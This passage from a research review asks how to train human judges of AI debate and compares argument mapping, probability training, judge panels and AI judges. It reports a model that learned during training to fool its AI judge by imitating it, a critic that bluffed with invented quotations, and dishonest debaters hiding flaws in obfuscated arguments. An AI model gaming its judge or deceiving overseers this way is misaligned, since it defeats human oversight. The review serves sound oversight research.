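Some of the steps that make a map readable can also make an argument look better than it was. Pirozelli and colleagues illustrate their system with a short text about a college that cares more about fees than merit. The writer mistakenly says that failing grades would lead to students "failing to drop out of the course", the opposite of what the argument needs. On the finished map, the claim is that failing students would cause them to drop out. The system also added two unstated premises, one of which is that the teacher has to do as the college's board wishes. These changes probably reflect what the writer meant. But if the system repaired a debater's contradiction or filled a gap in its argument in the same way, the judge would never learn about the flaw.

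Merging claims carries a different risk. In the debate about the bridge, B raised the flood and the deck's true limit in the same turn. If a model put both claims in one box, it would attach A's reply about the deck to that box, and A would seem to have answered the flood as well. The verdict depends on the flood alone, and the map would hide that point from a judge who might have noticed it in the transcript.

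The boxes in a map also look alike whatever is in them. Professionals who read argument diagrams disagree about how much the format helps. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* reports interviews with 19 people who work with structured arguments that a system is safe. Many thought that formal notation helped them organise information, but four were critical, and one complained that the notation added unnecessary elements to what should be premises and reasoning.

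### Checking a map

A map can be faithful to the transcript or to what went on inside the model that argued. Nowak and colleagues stress that their maps show only a model's stated reasoning, which may not be how the model reached its answer. Faithfulness to the transcript matters more for a debate judge, who is deciding on the arguments the two sides made.

The simplest way to check a map is to link every box to the words it came from and list the sentences the map leaves out. A judge could then see that nothing on the map covers the flood, and could inspect added premises separately if they were in a different colour. Researchers could also test the mapping model on altered transcripts. If they deleted A's reply to an objection, the map should show that objection as unanswered and otherwise stay the same.

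People can check a sample of the maps by hand. In Wang and colleagues' study, two people examined 180 maps and found structural faults in only five, after the team had repeatedly improved its instructions to the model. However, these maps covered short puzzles, and the model had written the reasoning itself instead of extracting it from an argument between two opponents.

AI models can check every map, though less dependably. In Nowak and colleagues' program, a panel of models votes on each map and sends faulty ones back for repair. In one demonstration, two of the three models rejected a draft because its two supporting reasons were not connected to the conclusion, which left only the objections in place. If the repairs fail, the user still gets the last version and can read the panel's criticisms. Nobody has yet compared the panel's votes with human ratings.

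A faithful map can still contain false claims and bad inferences. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that checks for both. It divides a model's reasoning into steps and works out which steps depend on which. It then searches the web for evidence on the factual steps, and translates the inferences into formal logic so that a solver can test whether each conclusion follows. The program flags a factual step whenever sources conflict or are missing, and the user has to decide whether the step is actually wrong. On a question that published sources don't cover, it could flag almost every factual step.

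### A map, a course or both

Ready-made maps take far less of a judge's time than the 120 hours of the Princeton seminar. In Wang and colleagues' study, participants learned to read the maps from a tutorial, and the whole session, including 15 problems and two surveys, averaged 47 minutes. Judges must check a new map for every debate, but the extra time adds up slowly. If checking a map added five minutes to each verdict, a judge would have to decide 1,440 debates before the extra time reached 120 hours.

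The benefits are harder to compare. Courses raised scores on reasoning tests that students took without maps, while Wang and colleagues measured how people handled wrong answers when they had a map. They did not test whether people judged better afterwards without one. A programme that relied on maps would need one for every debate, and its judges could misjudge debates whenever the mapping model failed.

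Maps and training may well work better together than apart. Untrained readers in experiments by Dwyer and colleagues could barely tell which side a statement was on, and Ought's judges overlooked gaps in the support. A short course could teach judges to do both better. Judges would not need to become good at drawing maps, which takes most of the time in a semester course. They would practise tracing a box to the side it helps, comparing boxes with the transcript, and asking what evidence a conclusion needs before looking at the evidence on the map. Some practice maps should contain planted mistakes, so that judges don't learn to accept whatever the software draws.

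The programme could reserve full training for a few people. Two seminars on the Princeton model would produce 30 skilled mappers and take about 3,600 hours of their time, a small fraction of the time needed to train every judge that way. Those 30 could audit a sample of the software's maps and correct the mapping model, while the other judges took the short course. How much time this saves depends on whether a short course is enough for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, since maps alone did little for them.

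## Which errors would remain however well the judge is trained?

Some of the mistakes judges now make are careless, and training could prevent many of them. Khan and colleagues attributed a quarter of the wrong verdicts in their debates to judges who misread the exchange or overlooked key evidence. A perfectly attentive judge would still go wrong when a decisive fact was missing, when nobody could find the flaw in a long argument, or when people in general were mistaken about the question. Debaters trained to win could also learn to seek out the remaining errors.

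### Facts the judge doesn't have

In the debate about the bridge, the transcript would be the same whether the flood was real or invented. Suppose a hundred debates produced that transcript and the flood was real in 60 of them. A judge who has only the transcript can't tell the 60 from the 40, so the best policy is to believe in the flood every time and be right 60 times. In general, if the decisive claim is true in a share r of such debates, no such judge can expect an accuracy above the larger of r and 1 − r.

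Only further evidence can raise that limit, but training could bring a judge closer to it and teach the judge to report 60% confidence instead of 90%. Accurate confidence reports are useful because the people running the programme can review the verdicts the judge was unsure of.

Judges will probably know less of what matters as AI systems improve. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed earlier work that seemed to show that simple forms of oversight work. They found that the human evaluators had probably benefited from knowing things the models did not, an advantage that shrinks as models become more capable. Debate can make up for some of this lost advantage. Carro and colleagues suggest that it helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when it has to change a belief the judge already holds.

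Some knowledge is hard to convey in a debate, however. An experienced radiologist may be right to be 90% sure of a diagnosis without being able to prove it to a layperson. Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano, who ran debate experiments with human debaters, think this is common. Experts often trust a concept because it has worked for them for years, and they can't turn that experience into a short argument that a layperson can check step by step. UK AISI raises the same worry in its 2025 sketch of how a developer might argue that a system trained by debate is safe. If some truths can be learned only from many examples, the honest side may know the answer and still have no good argument for it. A judge who has learned to demand an explicit reason for every claim could be especially likely to rule against that side.

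### Flaws that nobody can find

In the game about counting primes, Bob could always say which half of the range contained Alice's mistake. Real debaters have limited computing power and sometimes can't. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that dishonest debaters could exploit this. In their debates about physics problems, a dishonest debater could often construct what they called an obfuscated argument, which has a fatal error that is very hard to locate.

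Suppose a dishonest debater defends a false answer with a hundred steps, all of which have to be correct. One is wrong, but neither debater knows which. The honest debater has other grounds for knowing that the answer is false, so there must be a flaw somewhere, but can say only that each step has a small chance of containing it. The judge has time to check five steps. The chance that the flawed one is among them is

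5 / 100 = 5%.

The other 95% of the time, the judge finds five sound steps and an opponent who can't point to a mistake.

Now suppose that the long argument is honest and all hundred steps are sound. The dishonest debater says that there must be a flaw somewhere, but that it is impossible to say where. The judge checks five steps and finds nothing wrong. This looks almost exactly like the first case. A judge who began by thinking the two cases equally likely should now put the chance that the argument is sound at

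0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.51.

The five checks have moved the judge's confidence by about one percentage point.

Mapping the arguments wouldn't help the judge tell which one is dishonest, because both maps would show a hundred plausible co-premises. The judge couldn't rely on length either, because honest arguments can also be long. Barnes and Christiano mapped honest arguments about their physics problems, and these maps had around 30 boxes with less than half of the argument filled in.

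The judge would also need to be extraordinarily well calibrated. Barnes and Christiano found that an honest debater could often win only if the judge was at least 99% sure of a single small claim, which they thought was probably unreasonable to expect. Even that level of confidence doesn't go far in a long argument. If the steps are independent and the judge is 99% sure of each, confidence in all hundred is

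0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

Michael and colleagues' judges were overconfident when they felt nearly certain. A course might correct some of this overconfidence, but telling a 99% chance of being right from a 96% chance on an unfamiliar subject takes much finer judgment.

The honest debater can sometimes answer a dishonest argument without identifying which of its claims is false. RSA-2048 is a huge number that its makers chose because it is hard to factor. A quick test shows that it has factors without finding them. A dishonest debater who denies this could claim that there are no prime factors below some number X and none above it. One of the claims must be false, but an opponent who could reliably identify the false one could also factor the number. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to cause trouble in practice. The honest debater could explain that a flaw in the proof of the test would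 be much easier to find than a factor, so failing to find a flaw is stronger evidence than failing to find a factor. But that defence requires the honest debater to know that a flaw would have been found, and to convince the judge of it, even though people have believed mistaken proofs for years.

Training could at least teach judges that five successful checks are weak evidence for an argument that needs all of its hundred steps. It could also teach them to prefer arguments that fail only if many steps are wrong. If 20 of the hundred steps had to be flawed for the argument to fail, five random checks would find at least one of them 68% of the time. Mapping courses already teach the relevant distinction between co-premises, which are all needed, and separate reasons, which each support the conclusion independently. But a judge who rejected every long chain of co-premises would also reject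 true conclusions that have no other proof.

### Asking the opponent for probabilities

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, deal with the problem by changing the opponent's job. In their version, the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw:

1. The prover, Alice, gives an answer and breaks the case for it into a few sub-claims.
2. The estimator, Bob, states how likely each sub-claim is to be true.
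3. Alice picks one of Bob's probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that sub-claim until they reach one small enough for a person to judge.

In the last round, Alice's reward is

a × (h − p),

where p is Bob's probability, and h is 1 if the person accepts the claim and 0 otherwise. The value of a is +1 if Alice called Bob's figure too low, −1 if she called it too high, and 0 if she called it about right. Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses. In earlier rounds, a similar rule punishes Bob for probabilities that don't fit the ones he gave before.

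Suppose Alice uses the argument with one hidden flaw in a hundred steps. Bob gives each step a 99% chance of being true. Alice can't find the flaw either, so she chooses a step at random and says that 99% is too low. She usually gains 0.01, but one time in a hundred she hits the flaw and loses 0.99. On average she gains

0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.

Bob can therefore maintain that the whole argument is wrong without pretending to know where. He can't get away with doubting everything, though. If Alice is honest and Bob gives a true step only a 40% chance, she can challenge that figure and gain 0.6. (The proof allows only a few sub-claims at a time, because Bob's work grows exponentially with their number, so a real debate would spread the hundred steps over several rounds.)

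An honest Alice can win reliably only if she knows the answer to every sub-claim she raises and her argument is stable. Suppose each sub-claim's answer has a probability of at most ε of being wrong. The argument is ρ-stable if, for any ε, the conclusion then changes with a probability of at most ρ × ε. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn that majority, so ρ is 4. For a conclusion that needs all of a hundred steps, ρ is 100, and a 1% chance of error in each step could be enough to overturn it. The paper's July 2026 revision corrects an earlier definition of stability that had left a mistake in the main theorem.

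If Alice's argument is unstable, she tends to lose even when she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because their method can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones, so preventing obfuscated arguments from winning means rejecting some correct answers too. They suggest that debaters might support mathematical claims, which often depend on every step, with proofs that a computer can check.

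Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, offer a simpler method for the same kinds of problem. Bob first checks how sensitive Alice's argument is to errors in its sub-claims. If it is too sensitive, she loses at once. Otherwise, he picks a sub-claim at random, with odds calculated from the structure of the argument. In the example of the studies, if Alice is wrong about the majority, at least a quarter of the studies she counts as favourable are not, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of picking one of those. If the argument has three levels like this, a single debate catches her at least

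(1/4)³ = 1/64

of the time, and about 300 debates would catch her with 99% probability.

Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better if it can find the flaw only by asking a person about individual steps. If an argument needs all of its hundred steps, a method must ask at least 90 questions to be right 95% of the time. This limit applies even when the person answers every question correctly, so training would not remove it.

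In this method, Bob needs to understand the structure of the argument, but he doesn't need to know which parts are false. People must also confirm that the sub-claims, if true, would establish the conclusion, and training in mapping could help with that. It would help less in the final round, where the judge sees one small claim with nothing to map. UK AISI points out that a debater could define a word one way in one sub-claim and another way in the next. Someone who mapped the whole argument might notice this, but a judge who saw only the final claim would not.

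Both results are mathematical, and UK AISI lists a trial of the prover-estimator method with human participants as an experiment still to be done. Real evidence may also be hard to fit into the mathematics. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that debate has no good way of combining correlated evidence, such as ten studies that share a faulty data set and so don't provide ten separate reasons.

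### Mistakes that people share

These methods assume that the person's answers are correct. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, considers what happens when some of those answers are wrong. His model starts from a large tree of every argument and counter-argument on a question. The leaves, at the ends of the branches, are small questions that people answer, and a fixed procedure combines their answers into a verdict. Working through the whole tree would take far too much work, so debate serves as a shortcut to the tree's verdict.

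In this model, the design of the tree includes how to train judges, when to consult people and whether to allow counter-arguments. If poor answers at the leaves make the full tree give the wrong verdict, even a perfect shortcut will give the same wrong verdict. In a separate comment, Irving gives the example of companies that plan to use AI systems for safety research. People love to be optimistic about new safety schemes, so they might approve a bad one however thoroughly the systems had debated it.

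UK AISI expects judges' random errors to average out during the AI's training. A judge who makes a random mistake in one verdict out of five still rewards the right answer four times as often as the wrong one. But if all judges make the same mistake on one question out of five, they reward the wrong answer to those questions every time. Giving judges practice with feedback can correct a shared mistake only where somebody knows the right answer.

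Irving assumes that people are wrong on at most a small share of questions, ε, and that nobody knows which ones. He then lets Bob, the debater trying to refute Alice, write a rule that picks out up to a share ε of all questions, and replace the person's answers to those questions with anything he likes. With ε at 1% and 10,000 possible questions, Bob can overrule 100 answers. If Alice's case depends on a single answer, he will overrule it, so she can win only with a case that would hold even if any 1% of the answers were wrong.

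Better training would reduce ε. If it fell from 2% to 1%, Bob could overrule half as many answers, and Alice could win with arguments that were previously too fragile.

Judges' error rate depends on which questions you count. They might be wrong about only 100 of the 10,000 questions people normally meet. But trained debaters don't pick questions at random, and they might steer most debates towards those 100. Judges who had scored 99% in ordinary tests would then be wrong most of the time. Researchers can see which questions the debaters end up asking, so they could train judges on those, but they would still have to assume that the judges' answers were mostly right.

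Wei Dai, commenting on Irving's proposal, asked how anyone could choose a value for ε. Measuring it requires correct answers to compare with the judges' answers, and for many of the questions that matter there are none. Irving replied that researchers can sometimes get more accurate answers for comparison by giving a team of experts more time. Alternatively, they could raise ε until the system stopped making useful progress and then lower it a little. Irving conceded that this option "isn't amazing", since it sets the safety margin by how much caution still allows useful progress.

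Dai also doubted that Alice could defend a true answer against Bob's new power. Questions about any one subject are a tiny share of all possible questions. If questions about bridges make up 0.1% of the total and Bob may overrule 1%, he can overrule every answer about bridges, and Alice can never show that the lorry can cross. (Dai's own example was whether a computer program will ever stop running.) Irving's reply did not address this point. Measuring ε only on the questions that debaters ask might reduce the problem, but Bob could still overrule the most important of them.

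UK AISI suggests holding trial debates in subjects such as mathematics, where experimenters can check the verdicts. But judges might make different mistakes in other subjects, where researchers could look for known biases and would miss any that nobody had thought of. It is also unclear how low the error rate needs to be. People would judge only some of the debates, and an AI model that imitates them would judge the rest. Training people does not correct the errors that this model adds.

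A 2026 theoretical paper by Voudouris and others examines systematic judge error. According to Carro and colleagues, it shows that such errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries might reduce the risk. It also argues that judges must be reliable on every claim a debater could lead them to, not just on average. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their own experiment doesn't test this, because they assigned each debater a fixed statement to defend.

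*AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues) lists five bottlenecks in human supervision: biased judgement, conflicting values, limited attention, difficulty reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, and lack of the expertise needed to check an answer. A mapping course could plausibly help with attention and some biases. It wouldn't give judges the missing expertise or resolve disagreements that arise because they want different things.

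### Debaters that learn what works

Carro and colleagues note that researchers have already seen AI debaters learn during training to exploit the judge. Debaters would have the same incentive to exploit human judges, including well-trained ones.

AI debaters could cancel much of a course's benefit by adapting to it. Suppose there are two kinds of bad argument, and the course teaches judges to catch only the first. The invented figures below show how often a bad argument wins.

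| | First kind | Second kind | Debaters use both equally | Debaters use whichever wins more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the course | 30% | 20% | 25% | 30% |
| After the course | 5% | 20% | 12.5% | 20% |

A test with the original debaters, who use both kinds equally, would show that the course had halved the judges' errors. But once the debaters had adapted, the judges' error rate would fall only from 30% to 20%, so their worst weakness matters more here than their average error rate. A course that taught judges to catch only the second kind would not help against adapted debaters, because they would already be using the first.

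In practice, the gains might hold up better than this, because honest debaters adapt too. If judges have learned to look for unanswered objections, an honest debater has a reason to state objections clearly and point out when the other side ignores them. Training might give honest debaters an advantage, since true objections are easier to make.

That advantage disappears when the honest debater can't find the flaw. If trained judges catch ordinary bad inferences, dishonest debaters gain less from them and may switch to obfuscated arguments. If so, training judges successfully would increase the need for something like the prover-estimator method.

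### Whether training would move judges across the threshold

Irving and Askell conjectured that debate improves judges who are above some threshold of ability and makes the rest worse. The closest thing to a test comes from the AI judges in Carro and colleagues' experiment. Debate lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, from 72% to 48%, and raised that of GPT-5.2, a much stronger one, from 85% to 90%. Both changes fit the conjecture, but Claude Sonnet 4 started at the same level as GPT-5.2 and fell to 79%, although that drop could be due to chance.

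The experimenters also instructed some copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a true or a false general belief about the subject. In panels of three, debate raised the accuracy of copies with true beliefs from 91% to 97% and lowered the accuracy of copies with false beliefs from 11% to 4%. Irving and Askell described this kind of amplification. People who started with false beliefs became more accurate instead. The AI judges may have just been following the instruction to hold a belief, so their results are weak evidence of how a stubborn person would judge.

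Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate works best when the gap in ability between judge and debaters is neither too small nor too large. If that is right, whether a judge is skilled enough depends on the debaters' ability as well as the judge's. A course might prepare judges well enough for today's systems, but they could fall short again when the systems improve.

Under Irving's model of human error, a single sharp threshold seems unlikely. An argument that holds up when 2% of answers are wrong also holds up when 1% are. Each question has its own threshold, so if training lowers the error rate on every kind of question, it would bring judges' error rates below some of these thresholds, and debate could settle more questions than before without losing any. Training would not help where the answer depends on a fact that nobody can show the judge, or on a hundred steps that must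 all be right.

Training that only replaced some errors with others could leave judges no better off once debaters had adapted, even if average scores rose at first. For example, a course might teach people to catch overgeneralisations but make them more likely to accept circular arguments.

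## Would other ways of improving judgement do more?

A debate programme could spend its judges' training time on practice debates or lessons in probability instead of argument mapping. The Princeton seminar took about 120 hours per student, and mapping's advantage over other ways of teaching reasoning is at most about a third of a standard deviation. The programme could also look for people who already judge well, have several people judge each debate, or leave most of the judging to an AI model.

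### Practice with feedback

Debate researchers have trained their judges mainly by having them practise judging. Neither Michael and colleagues nor Khan and colleagues compared their judges with unpractised ones, so the judges' high scores don't show how much the practice helped. Parrish and colleagues measured a gain of only about four percentage points, whether or not the judges had arguments to read.

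Personnel psychologists have studied a similar problem for decades, because employers want managers to rate staff accurately. At first they warned raters about common errors, with inconsistent results. In 1981 two of them proposed frame-of-reference training, which gives raters a shared standard instead. The trainer defines each quality they will score, describes good and poor performance, and shows a practice video. Trainees rate the person in the video and compare their ratings, and then the trainer explains which rating was right and why. A session takes about 45 minutes.

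*Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) combines over four times as many studies as the previous meta-analysis, from 1994. It finds that the training makes ratings more accurate, although some measures of accuracy improve more than others.

Training may help most with judging poor performance. In four experiments between 2007 and 2012, 471 American students watched videos of one manager handling a meeting well and another handling it badly. Trained and untrained students gave the good manager similar ratings, but the untrained students rated the bad one too highly. The difference between the two managers accounted for 55% of the variation in the trained students' ratings and 34% in the untrained students'. A similar effect would be valuable in debate, where accepting a bad answer does more damage than rejecting a good one. But the experiments used only one video for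 each level of performance. The untrained students also had no practice video, so some of the benefit may have come from practice alone.

*Rater training*, a study that separated the parts of the method, supports that explanation. Repeated practice at rating improved accuracy, and feedback improved it further. The taught content increased agreement among raters but did not make them more accurate than a carefully designed control group. A meta-analysis of a related skill, *The Effectiveness of Training to Improve Person Perception Accuracy* (2012), found that the type of training mattered more than its length.

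For a debate programme, this is a reason to prefer practice on debates with known answers to lectures about argument. At six minutes each, a judge could read ten of Carro and colleagues' 600-word debates in an hour and learn after each one which side was right. But the comparison with personnel ratings only partly fits. Those raters watched the behaviour they were judging, and nobody was trying to mislead them. "Accurate" in that research also usually means close to the ratings of experts, who may all make the same mistake.

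### An hour of probability

In a series of large randomised trials, the Good Judgment Project tested a training course that took no more than an hour. From 2011 to 2015, the project competed in four forecasting tournaments sponsored by IARPA, each lasting about nine months. Volunteers gave probabilities for events such as a Russian missile test, and could revise them until the outcome was known. The project randomly assigned some volunteers to the course, which taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, update in proportion to new evidence, average independent estimates and watch for common biases.

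Trained forecasters had better Brier scores than untrained ones by 10% in the first year, 12% in the second, 6% in the third and 7% in the fourth. (The averages printed for the fourth year put the untrained group ahead, but the text reports an improvement, so those averages are probably misprinted.) In the first three years, the advantage was between about 0.3 and 0.6 standard deviations of the forecasters' scores. Each score was an average over more than 30 questions, so it contained much less random variation than a score on a single reasoning test would, which makes differences look larger on this scale. Even so, the effect is comparable with the Princeton seminar's advantage over an ordinary semester, and the training took less than a hundredth of the time.

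The benefit also lasted, with trained forecasters ahead at both the start and the end of each tournament. They could see their scores and rankings throughout, however, so this shows that the benefit lasts when months of practice with feedback follow the lesson. Practice without the lesson seems to have helped less. People who had competed in an earlier year were not significantly more accurate than newcomers, although those who updated their forecasts more often did better.

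A 10% better Brier score doesn't necessarily mean more correct verdicts. Suppose a judge says 90% in every debate and is right in 75% of them. On the project's scale, which runs from 0 (perfect) to 2, the judge scores

2 × (0.75 × 0.1² + 0.25 × 0.9²) = 0.42.

If the judge learns to say 75% instead, the score falls to 0.375, an improvement of about 11%, with no change in verdicts. A well-calibrated judge could improve by the same amount by raising their accuracy from 70% to 75%. The training did reduce overconfidence, so at least part of its effect came from better calibration.

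In the first year, some volunteers took a different course that taught them to question their assumptions and identify the main causes at work, similar to the training intelligence analysts were already getting. They improved by 11%, as much as those who learned about probability. Both courses also covered biases, so the trial doesn't show which elements helped. In the fourth year, forecasters could report which principles they had used, and those who reported comparing an event with similar past events were more accurate. Analysts using ACH tended to skip this comparison, and argument maps leave it out.

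The forecasters could research each question for months, whereas a judge has only the transcript. The course might help a judge decide how much an argument should change an initial estimate, but nobody has tested it on debates.

### Choosing people who already judge well

*Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) lists training as one of four reasons for the Good Judgment Project's success. Another was moving the best forecasters into elite teams. These "superforecasters" stayed ahead for years, which suggests that skill of this kind persists, though working with other excellent forecasters may have helped.

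Tests given in advance would identify good judges only roughly. In the tournaments, numeracy and the ability to resist tempting wrong answers predicted accuracy most consistently, while measures of motivation did not. The personal qualities tested, together with training and practice, explained only 10% to 20% of the differences in accuracy. Recchia and colleagues found only a weak link between numeracy and success at supervising a chatbot.

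A trial period would be more informative, but a short one is unreliable. In Michael and colleagues' model, a good judge (one standard deviation above average) is right about 90% of the time and a weak one (one below) about 79%. The weak judge would match or beat the good one about 35% of the time if both judged ten debates, and about 8% of the time if they judged 50. At six minutes a debate, 50 debates take five hours, so a programme that kept the best sixth of its candidates would use about 30 hours of candidates' time for every judge it hired. Each judge hired would be perhaps five or six percentage points more accurate than average.

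That is much less than 120 hours, but it needs six candidates for every judge. The trial also needs questions with known answers, and skill at those may not carry over to harder ones. Khan and colleagues avoided known answers by choosing judges who agreed with one another and explained their verdicts well. The rater research gives reason for caution about selecting for agreement, since training can raise agreement without raising accuracy, and judges also agree when they all fall for the same rhetoric.

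### Several judges for each debate

A panel can be more accurate than its members if they make different mistakes. Carro and colleagues tested this by sorting 216 people who had already judged debates separately into 72 groups of three, each made up of people who had read the same debate. With a simple majority vote, the groups' accuracy was 43.1% before the debate and 62.5% after it. When each vote counted in proportion to the judge's stated confidence, accuracy was 45.8% before the debate and 65.3% after it, the best result for people in the study.

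Most of that 19-point rise comes from reading the debate. It is fairer to compare the panels with single judges who had also read one. Across the three experiments the groups came from, 190 of 324 people (58.6%) were right after reading a debate. Voting therefore added about four points, and weighting by confidence added about three more. The last three points amount to two panels out of 72, so they could easily be due to chance.

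A four-point gain is what simple arithmetic predicts. If three judges are each right with probability p and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

For p = 0.586, the formula gives 0.63, almost exactly the observed 62.5%. It also explains why panels improved more than individuals. Individual accuracy rose from 48.5% before the debate to 58.6% after it, and a majority vote makes a group less accurate than its members when they are below 50% and more accurate when they are above it. Irving and Askell only guessed that debate has a threshold, but majority voting certainly has one, at 50%. On a question that only 30% of judges get right, a panel of three would be right 22% of the time.

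Panels also make training more valuable. If a course raised each judge's accuracy from 59% to 64%, the accuracy of a three-judge panel would rise from about 63% to 70%, a gain of seven points rather than five. This depends on the judges still making different mistakes. If the course taught them all to overlook circular arguments, for instance, they would vote wrongly on the same debates.

Letting judges talk to each other did not improve their accuracy further. In one experiment, 127 people read a debate and then discussed it in small groups for three to ten minutes, with a neutral coordinator. They were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Their average confidence rose from 56 out of 100 before they read the debate to 71 by the end. In another experiment, 105 people each discussed the question with two AI models that argued for opposite answers. Accuracy went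 from 54.3% to 57.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Carro and colleagues found that when three AI judges running the same model had to reach agreement, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Accuracy fell most, from 92.6% to 81.9%, on panels where most members had started with a true general belief. When agreement wasn't required, a lone judge with a true belief gave up the right answer more often (25.8% of the time) than a lone judge with a false belief accepted it (17.7%). In panels that mixed different models and personas, the pattern reversed, and discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. People may behave differently, but on this evidence the safest design is to collect independent votes from varied judges.

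Stated confidence can also be used to weight judges' votes. People who had read a debate were right 61.3% of the time overall, but those who reported at least 75% confidence were right 74.0% of the time. Those who reported at least 85% confidence were right 75.0% of the time, so they were still overconfident. An hour of probability training might therefore improve a weighted vote even if it changed no individual verdict.

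### AI models as judges

Much debate training now uses no human judge. In a post about their experiment, Kenton and colleagues explain that an AI agent's single attempt at a task can run to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), far too many for people to read quickly. They expect current models to judge the training of the next generation. If they are right, training human judges matters less, so the comparison should include how well AI judges perform.

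Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, using a smaller, fixed Gemini model as the judge. Without an opponent, the model soon learned to fool the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained passages that imitated the judge or a critic. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

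With a critic arguing against each solution, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers, which developers wouldn't have in practice, reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The stability matters more than the two-point gain in peak accuracy, because developers who can't check the answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

To get this result, the researchers had to limit the length of the critic's critiques. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques, which the judge favoured, and won almost every time. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but may also have kept the critic from explaining subtle errors. This is one answer to Irving and Askell's sixth question, whether restrictions on the debaters would make judging easier. A rule like this takes none of the judges' time and would be worth trying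 with people before a long course.

Another rule change, letting the solver reply to the critic, partly made up for a weak judge. The researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words. The critic then bluffed, often by inventing quotations, and easily swayed the judge. When the solver could reply, accuracy with the weakened judge was almost the same as with the normal judge and no reply.

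Elasky and colleagues tested debate on programming and logic problems without training the debaters. They used five pairs of models, each with a stronger debater and a weaker judge. In three pairs, adding a critic improved the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones by 7 to 16 points, on a measure that weights both kinds of answer equally. The share of wrong answers the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two pairs, the critic made no difference.

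Unlike the others, the successful pairs combined a critic that was better than the judge at recognising correct answers with a judge that checked the critic's claims instead of merely summarising them. In the unsuccessful pairs, judges checked much less once a critic had spoken. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but training could try to teach people, through practice with feedback, to check claims before accepting them. This habit would not help where the judge has no means of checking, as with the flood at the bridge.

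AI judges can also get worse after reading a debate. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.2 was the only model without an assigned belief that improved significantly, while all three small open models lost accuracy. The larger models that debate did not help were still more accurate than people judging alone. Carro and colleagues think the relevant facts were probably in the models' training data. The models would not have this advantage on questions that nobody has answered yet.

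### Where trained people would still matter

People still provide some of the labels that AI systems learn from. Elasky and colleagues note that developers rely substantially on human experts, AI ratings or both in areas where no program can check the answer, such as creative writing and experimental design. Human labels are expensive. Developers usually collect them before training starts, so an error in them can affect every later verdict by a model trained on them. Even when AI models give the ratings, experts often write the marking criteria and select the data.

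Kenton and colleagues expect people to design the rules of debate, audit the results and improve the procedure. Good auditors would make a large difference. Suppose an AI judge's error rate doubles from 10% to 20% during training, and auditors recheck a random sample of its verdicts before and after. If the judge is wrong in a share e of cases and an auditor is right in a share a, they disagree in a share

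e × a + (1 − e) × (1 − a).

With auditors who are right 80% of the time, disagreement rises from 26% to 32%, and the programme must recheck about 900 verdicts at each stage to have a four in five chance of detecting the rise. With auditors who are right 95% of the time, disagreement rises from 14% to 23%, and about 290 verdicts give the same chance. The calculation assumes that auditors and the AI judge make unrelated mistakes. If the same arguments fool both, the audit will miss the problem however many verdicts it covers.

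People could also decide disputed cases. If an AI judge votes several times on each debate, as Kenton and colleagues' did, a programme could send debates with evenly split votes to a person. These debates would be unusually hard, so an auditor might spend half an hour on one and have time to draw an argument map. Audits and disputes would need far fewer people than judging every debate, so a programme could train each person for longer.

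For an ordinary judge with an hour for training, there is better evidence for a short lesson in probability and practice on debates with known answers than for mapping. Independent votes from other judges are worth adding wherever judges are right more than half the time. Nobody has compared these methods directly, and the effects in the table use different measures, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

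| Method | Size of effect | Time per judge | Closeness of the evidence to AI debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument mapping course | 0 to 0.34 standard deviations over other reasoning courses | Up to 120 hours | Distant: reasoning tests and essays |
| Practice judging, with answers | About 4 points, with or without arguments | A few hours | Close, but no unpractised comparison group |
| Rater training | Real differences explain 55% of variation in ratings, up from 34% | 45 minutes | Distant: ratings of managers |
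| Probability training | 6% to 12% better Brier scores | Up to 1 hour, then months of forecasting | Moderate: real uncertainty, but no debaters |
| Selection | About 5 points over an average judge, if selection works well | About 30 hours of candidates' time | Close: estimated from 19 people |
| Panel of three, voting separately | About 4 points, or 7 with weighted votes | Three times the judging time | Direct: people judging AI debates |
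| AI judge, with a critic added | 2 points at the peak, and no later collapse | None | Direct for training, but with no human judges |

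## What experiment would answer the question directly?

As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have trained people in any form of argument analysis and then tested them on AI debates. UK AISI's research agenda takes many of its questions about human supervision from Irving and Askell. It asks whether it would help to weight judges by confidence, let them talk to each other or give them more time, but not whether it would help to train them to analyse arguments. It also calls for small trial experiments to improve the design of later ones.

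### The nearest studies

One study taught people about fallacies but didn't test them on AI arguments. In *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies* (2026), researchers asked 59 people whether sentences from American election debates contained fallacies. They picked the two sentences that most people had called sound, and 20 people who had accepted them discussed one with two chatbots for about an hour. The chatbots maintained that the reasoning was flawed. Participants who changed their minds may have learned to spot a fallacy or may just have given in.

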